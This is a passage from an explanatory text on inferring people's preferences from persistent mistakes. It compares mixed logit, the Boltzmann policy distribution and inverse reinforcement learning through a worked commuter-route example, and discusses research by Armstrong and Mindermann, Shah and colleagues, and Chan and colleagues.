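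$$P(j_1, \dots, j_T) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{x_{i j_t t} \cdot b}}{\sum_j e^{x_{ijt} \cdot b}}\; dG(b)$$

The BPD has the same form, with a policy in place of the tastes b. It draws a policy once, multiplies the choice probabilities over occasions, and then averages over draws. If minutes are the only feature, the weight on minutes is a β specific to that person. An ordinary logit model gives everyone the same tastes. According to *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020), such a model can handle repeated choices only when the unobserved influences on them are uncorrelated over time.

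*Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018) applied mixed logit to a travel survey. In the model, each person has their own weights for transit time and parking cost, and their own general liking for public transport, all drawn from normal distributions. Because a weight on time applies to any route, it can still help predict a person's choices after one route is gone, unlike a liking for that particular route. The normal distribution implies that at least a few people prefer longer trips. The model treats every lasting difference between people as a difference in taste, so it would count a commuter's mistaken habit as something they want.

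*Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023) describes versions in which tastes vary between one person's choices as well as between people. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) also lets past choices change present utility, the possibility Heckman raised about unemployment.

### The commuter moves house

A change of task shows how much these explanations differ. Suppose the commuter has three routes to work, A (12 minutes), B (10 minutes) and C (15 minutes), and takes A on four mornings. They then move to a new home, with routes D, E and F. Routes B and D cross the same bridge. Routes A and F each start on a street that leads toward the office, and the other four start on streets that lead away from it.

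Four observers know all the travel times but explain the first four mornings differently. The first started with even odds on β = 1 and β = 0 per minute, and is now nearly sure the commuter picks at random. The second thinks the commuter wrongly expects congestion on the bridge to add five minutes. The third thinks the commuter looks only one street ahead, where the street toward the office seems three minutes better than the rest. Both the second and third assume β = 1. The fourth uses the BPD, with α = 1, β = 1 and a J that counts a single day.

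| Explanation | Old home: A again | New home: D (10 min, bridge) | New home: E (12 min) | New home: F (15 min, starts toward office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low β | 33% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Believes the bridge is congested | 91% | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| Looks one street ahead | 91% | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| BPD | 71% | 53% | 30% | 17% |

The false belief carries over because the bridge is on both maps. If the commuter had been wrong only about another street on route B, the model would predict an 88 percent chance of their choosing D, the better route, from the new home.

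The BPD learned the habit of taking A, but its forecast for the new home is the same as for a stranger, just as four dry mornings did not change its forecast for a wet one. Laidlaw and Dragan say that reward-based models tend to transfer more easily to new environments than imitation learning does. The BPD's prior does transfer, since a modeler can compute it for any map from the reward alone, but what the observer has learned about one person does not. A neural-network approximation doesn't automatically solve this, because Laidlaw and Dragan compute a distribution for each Overcooked layout, and a latent number that selects the left-hand pot in one kitchen's network may not mean anything in another's.

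### What a wrong trait costs

While the commuter lives in the old home, an observer cannot distinguish the false belief from short planning, however many mornings they watch, because the probability of choosing A is always 91 percent under both. After the move, the observer can distinguish them from the first morning's choice, because E is 20 times as likely under the false belief. Before seeing that choice, an observer who thinks the two explanations equally likely should assign E and F a probability of 48 percent each.

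A dislike of bridges equivalent to five minutes of travel would explain the commuter's choices on both maps as well as the false belief does. Telling the commuter that the bridge is clear could distinguish the two explanations, because only a commuter with the false belief should then start using it.

Holding the correct trait fixed gives much better predictions than the BPD. The false belief gives the original four mornings on A a combined probability of 68 percent, compared with 6 percent under the BPD, which also spreads probability over many other habits. But suppose the observer is certain of the false belief and the commuter is a short planner who takes F every day. The observer will keep giving F a probability of 5 percent, however often the commuter takes it. The BPD starts at 17 percent and reaches 59 percent after four mornings.

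A named trait also takes less data to learn than a whole policy. The quadcopter had to choose among about ten values of β, whereas a policy for Overcooked has thousands of parameters. This advantage depends on the modeler having found the right cause of the person's mistakes.

Even a correctly identified trait may change. A single trip across the bridge could end the false belief, much as the London Underground strike showed some commuters a better route, while a short planning horizon would probably persist through many such trips. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well. They model the person either as a learner whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero, or as one whose behavior approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods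 of inferring preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

An observer can also combine the approaches by giving the BPD a small initial probability in case none of the named traits is right. Suppose the observer starts with 45 percent on the false belief, 45 percent on short planning and 10 percent on the BPD. After the four mornings on A, the BPD's share falls to 1 percent, so including it barely changes the forecast for the new home, and the observer keeps most of the benefit of a correct trait. If the commuter then takes D twice, which neither trait predicts, the BPD's share rises to 60 percent, and the observer starts to doubt both traits.

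## Inferring what a person wants when their errors persist

A commuter who dislikes bridges and one who wrongly believes that the bridge is congested can make the same choices on every map. A navigation app has to distinguish them to help them, because it should keep the first commuter off the bridge and tell the second that it is clear. Most of the examples so far involved predicting actions from a known reward function, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* involves inferring the reward function from observed actions.

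### From actions to rewards by way of a policy

A reward function does not produce actions directly. The person first arrives at a policy, good or bad, and the policy produces the actions. An observer who doesn't know the policy has to average over all the policies the person might have. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis derived the resulting form of Bayes' rule for a reward function R:

$$p(R \mid h) \propto p(R)\int \Big[\prod_{i<t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big]\,p(\pi \mid R)\,d\pi$$

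As before, h is everything the observer has seen. The product is the probability of the observed actions under policy π, and p(π | R) describes which policies someone with reward function R tends to have. All of the observer's assumptions about human error go into p(π | R), and the formula works for any choice of that distribution.

In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to exp(ηQ\*), where Q\* is the expected return from taking the action and acting perfectly afterwards. The inverse temperature η is the same quantity as the previous section's personal β. It is unknown and has a gamma prior. Because R and η determine the policy, the average over policies becomes an average over η alone, and the observer can't learn which mistakes someone repeats.

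The method was tested on simulated demonstrators in mazes and randomly generated tasks. A sampling program proposed pairs of R and η and kept those that explained the demonstrator's actions well. It then computed a good policy for the inferred rewards. This policy scored higher on the demonstrator's true rewards than the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. But the demonstrators all followed softmax policies, the same kind of policy the model uses, so the test doesn't show whether the method works when errors persist.

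### Starting from the policy

In a second paper the same year, the two researchers called the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify". Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the order of inference. The observer first infers the policy from the actions, without considering rewards at all, and then asks which rewards would make that policy reasonably good:

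$$p(R \mid h) = \int p(R \mid \pi)\,p(\pi \mid h)\,d\pi$$

The definition of p(R | π) uses a tolerance ε. A reward function is possible only if, under it, π falls short of the best policy by less than ε from every starting state. The possible reward functions share the probability, equally if the observer has no reason to favor any of them. The observer then averages over a prior on ε. This prior on "policy optimality" assumes something about how much reward the person's mistakes lose, but nothing about their form.

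The observer samples policies from p(π | h) and calculates each one's loss under each candidate reward function. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, note that this is manageable for a finite list of reward functions but hard in general, because the observer has to consider every reward function that passes. Their simplified version uses the same parameters for the policy and the action values, which reintroduces the softmax.

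The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) fits the first of the two formulas:

$$p(\pi \mid R) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)\,e^{\beta J_R(\pi)}}{Z(R)}$$

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R. The normalizing constant Z(R) didn't matter while the reward function was known, but now it differs between the candidate reward functions. An observer who left it out would favor candidates that give higher returns, regardless of how the person behaved.

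### Does the commuter prefer route A?

Take the commuter with two routes again, with α = 0.2. The observer starts with even odds on two reward functions. Under one, the commuter prefers B, and always taking A costs 2 in units of β times return. The other is the mirror image, in which always taking B costs 2. With p as the daily chance of taking A, the BPD's density is proportional to

$$p^{-0.8}(1-p)^{-0.8}e^{-2p}\ \text{ if they prefer B,}\qquad p^{-0.8}(1-p)^{-0.8}e^{2p}\ \text{ if they prefer A}$$

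On the first morning, a commuter who prefers A chooses it with probability 0.798, and one who prefers B chooses A with probability 0.202. One morning on A therefore multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers A by 3.944. If the commuter drew a new policy every morning, four mornings on A would give odds of 3.944⁴, or 242 to 1.

If the person keeps one policy, the observer has to compare the probability of the whole streak under each preference. It is 0.672 for someone who prefers A and 0.110 for someone who prefers B, so the odds are only 6.1 to 1 in favor of A. The table also shows Boltzmann rationality with the same β and a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount factor, a habit that lowers total reward by 2 lowers reward by 0.2 each morning.

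| Mornings on route A | New policy every morning | One policy throughout (BPD) | Boltzmann rationality, same β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 242 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | about 900,000 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 40 | about 7 × 10²³ | 7.2 | about 3,000 |

At the same β, Boltzmann rationality gives lower odds than the BPD for the first nine mornings. But its odds keep growing as long as the commuter takes A, while the BPD's odds never exceed e², or about 7.4.

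The ceiling comes from the ratio of the two densities. At any given p, including the constants Z, this ratio is e^(4p−2), which is largest at p = 1, where it equals e². After enough mornings, the observer is sure that the commuter always takes A, and further mornings add no evidence about why. The observer knows only that the policy "always A" is e² times as common among people who prefer A as among people who prefer B, so the probability that this commuter prefers A can't rise above 88 percent.

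The habit is even weaker evidence if the commuter may not care which route they take. Suppose the observer initially gives equal probability to preferring A, preferring B and being indifferent. As the streak grows, these probabilities level off at 61 percent for preferring A, 8 percent for preferring B and 31 percent for indifference. They go no further because, at α = 0.2, indifferent people also tend to settle on one route.

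This caution depends on β. If the penalty is 2 per morning instead of 2 in total, the ceiling rises from e² to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to 1. At the temperature Laidlaw and Dragan used for Overcooked, a similar choice with one point of discounted return at stake would have a ceiling of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. Inferences from the BPD then become almost as confident as those from a model of independent errors, and just as wrong if the person's habit is a mistake. Changing α affects only how quickly the odds approach the ceiling. With the original penalty and α = 1, they reach 3.8 to 1 after four mornings.

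The policy-optimality prior also limits the odds. If the tolerance ε has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in the same units, there is a 13.5 percent probability that it is above 2. A preference for A explains "always A" at any tolerance, but a preference for B explains it only when ε is above 2. The two preferences are equally likely when ε is that high, so the odds in favor of A cannot exceed 13.8 to 1.

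To learn more, the observer has to see choices in different situations. Suppose someone who may prefer scenic routes to fast ones chooses the scenic option once in each of four unrelated places, with the same stakes as before. The BPD doesn't link such states, so each choice counts as separate evidence and the odds do reach 242 to 1. This may be too high for real people, who can carry a habit from one place to another. If someone follows the river out of habit in all four places, the BPD counts that single habit four times.

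### A prediction that Laidlaw and Dragan left untested

Laidlaw and Dragan expected the BPD to improve reward learning. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain people's behavior even when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behavior alone. They left testing the BPD in reward learning to future work.

A test could use their sequence model. For each candidate reward function, an experimenter would train a policy network, simulate games and train a transformer to predict the actions. Multiplying the probabilities the transformer gives to each of a player's actions in a recorded game approximates the probability of the whole sequence under that reward function, without calculating Z(R). But the product is very sensitive to small errors. Over 1,200 timesteps, an average error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each action changes the odds by a factor of e¹²,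 or about 160,000. The approximation might easily be off by that much for one candidate and not for another.

The players' frequent pauses could also mislead an observer. A candidate reward function that included a dislike of moving would explain the pauses very well, so the observer could conclude that the players want to rest, when most of them just can't press keys fast enough.

### Any behavior fits any preference

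More data may not solve this kind of problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. They show that even an observer who knows the person's whole policy can't tell which planner and reward function produced it, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

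For a commuter who always takes route A, the possible explanations include these:

| What the commuter wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Route A | Perfectly |
| Route B | Well in general, but with a habit of taking A here |
| Nothing in particular | They take A whatever they want |
| To avoid route A | They always do what is worst for them |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the last two explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do with explanations that seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program can produce the policy with a few extra instructions, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation "They take A whatever they want" needs a program hardly longer than that minimum. A realistic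 account also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, which should make its program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by the difficulty people have had in defining rationality. Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument applies only to languages that can express simple operations briefly.

Reversing the reward function is also simple. If a planner and a reward function explain someone's behavior, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that seeks the worst result, and this description is only two minus signs longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which the opposite reward comes with a sensible plan. Alice has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably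 can't beat her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he can. An observer could distinguish the two by examining how she reached her decision, provided they knew what each step in her thinking meant.

The BPD has the same symmetry. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward function leaves exp(βJ) unchanged, so no behavior can show which pair is right. The modeler rules out one pair by assuming β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption like this "normative" because it defines what counts as acting reasonably, and observation alone can't supply it. The ceiling of 7.4 to 1 illustrates their point, because once the observer knows the commuter's policy, the odds depend entirely on the penalty the modeler assumed.

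### Assumptions that could settle it

One reply is that people usually do fairly well by their own standards. Both the BPD and the policy-optimality prior rely on this assumption, which excludes the commuter who always does what is worst for them. But it does little to constrain habits that waste only a few minutes.

Another approach is to watch the person in several environments. A commuter who takes route A because they like its park should also choose routes with parks elsewhere. This works only if the person plans the same way everywhere. Even then, the observations can't rule out that the person has the opposite reward function and always seeks the worst result under it, because that would produce the same choices. A third approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks where their goal is obvious, then use those biases to interpret their choices in tasks where it isn't.

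Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to turn these replies into working programs. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged risks, and half also acted with random noise. They trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's actions from the rewards, assuming that the demonstrator planned the same way on every grid. One version learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. Another version, given no known rewards, first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together.

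The researchers scored each method by finding the optimal plan for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the possible true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
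|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned without known rewards, random start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the bias helped on average. For noisy demonstrators who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it, learning the bias from known rewards earned 98.5 percent, compared with 77 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. The method failed completely when it had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

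Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the errors of a neural-network planner outweigh the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results support this mainly for demonstrators without noise. With some noisy demonstrators, the exact planner earned less than 10 percent, which is why its average is so low.

The last column gives reason for caution about Laidlaw and Dragan's expectation. The randomly initialized network predicted actions best but inferred worthless rewards, while the exact planner predicted worst and inferred the most useful rewards. High accuracy was hard to achieve because many states have several equally good actions, but a model can clearly predict people well for reasons unrelated to what they want. The BPD's success at predicting Overcooked players is therefore only indirect evidence that it would infer their preferences correctly. Unlike the failed network,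 the BPD does have a safeguard, because it assumes from the start that better policies are more likely.

Games with known rewards could also help a modeler choose β and α for the BPD, by showing how much reward people usually lose and how consistent they are. But the BPD would not learn one person's bias from these games in a form that carries over to another task. Shah and colleagues train a network to learn such a bias, which requires assuming that people plan the same way across tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. All their demonstrators were simulated.

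### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's wants are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows how the person goes wrong. They simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random tasks. Each task had 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the exact bias and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward. For every bias except one modeled on loss aversion, some strength of the bias made 30 actions more informative about the reward than 30 actions by a perfectly rational person.

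In a driving simulation, an observer could infer drivers' goals more easily when the drivers planned less far ahead. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in the weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing and still gave the true reward function about a 25 percent chance. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. The observer then gave the true reward function about a 50 percent chance, on a geometric average.

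Random errors can also be informative. A perfect planner takes route B whether it saves one minute or five, but a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes A more often when the difference is small. After enough mornings, an observer can infer how much the commuter cares from how often they take A. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies the reward function completely, while a rational one provides no information about it. A BPD commuter's choices are much less informative. After a thousand mornings, an observer knows almost exactly how often that commuter takes A, but this frequency is a single draw from a wide distribution, and people with quite different stakes could have drawn the same one.

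The benefit disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring their behavior and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally.

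The commuter can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose the commuter prefers B but has taken A four times, and two observers each started with a 50 percent probability that the commuter prefers B. The observer who treats each morning as a new draw lowers this to 0.4 percent, while the one who uses the BPD lowers it to 14 percent. Both would have been more accurate if they had ignored this commuter's choices. But if people choose policies as the BPD assumes, about one in seven commuters with this record prefers B, so 14 percent is the right probability.

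Observers don't necessarily need a perfect model of a person's bias. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. But observers needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, and the BPD doesn't specify any type of bias. It may protect an observer from overconfidence without providing the extra information that a correct bias model would.

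These simulations would be a good test of the BPD. With 10 states and two actions, a policy has only 10 free numbers, so an experimenter could calculate the BPD by direct sampling, without a neural network or a discriminator. The simulated people could have biases that the BPD's designers did not choose, and their true rewards would be known. Comparing the BPD with Boltzmann rationality, the correct bias model and the prior would show how much of the loss from a wrong model the BPD avoids.
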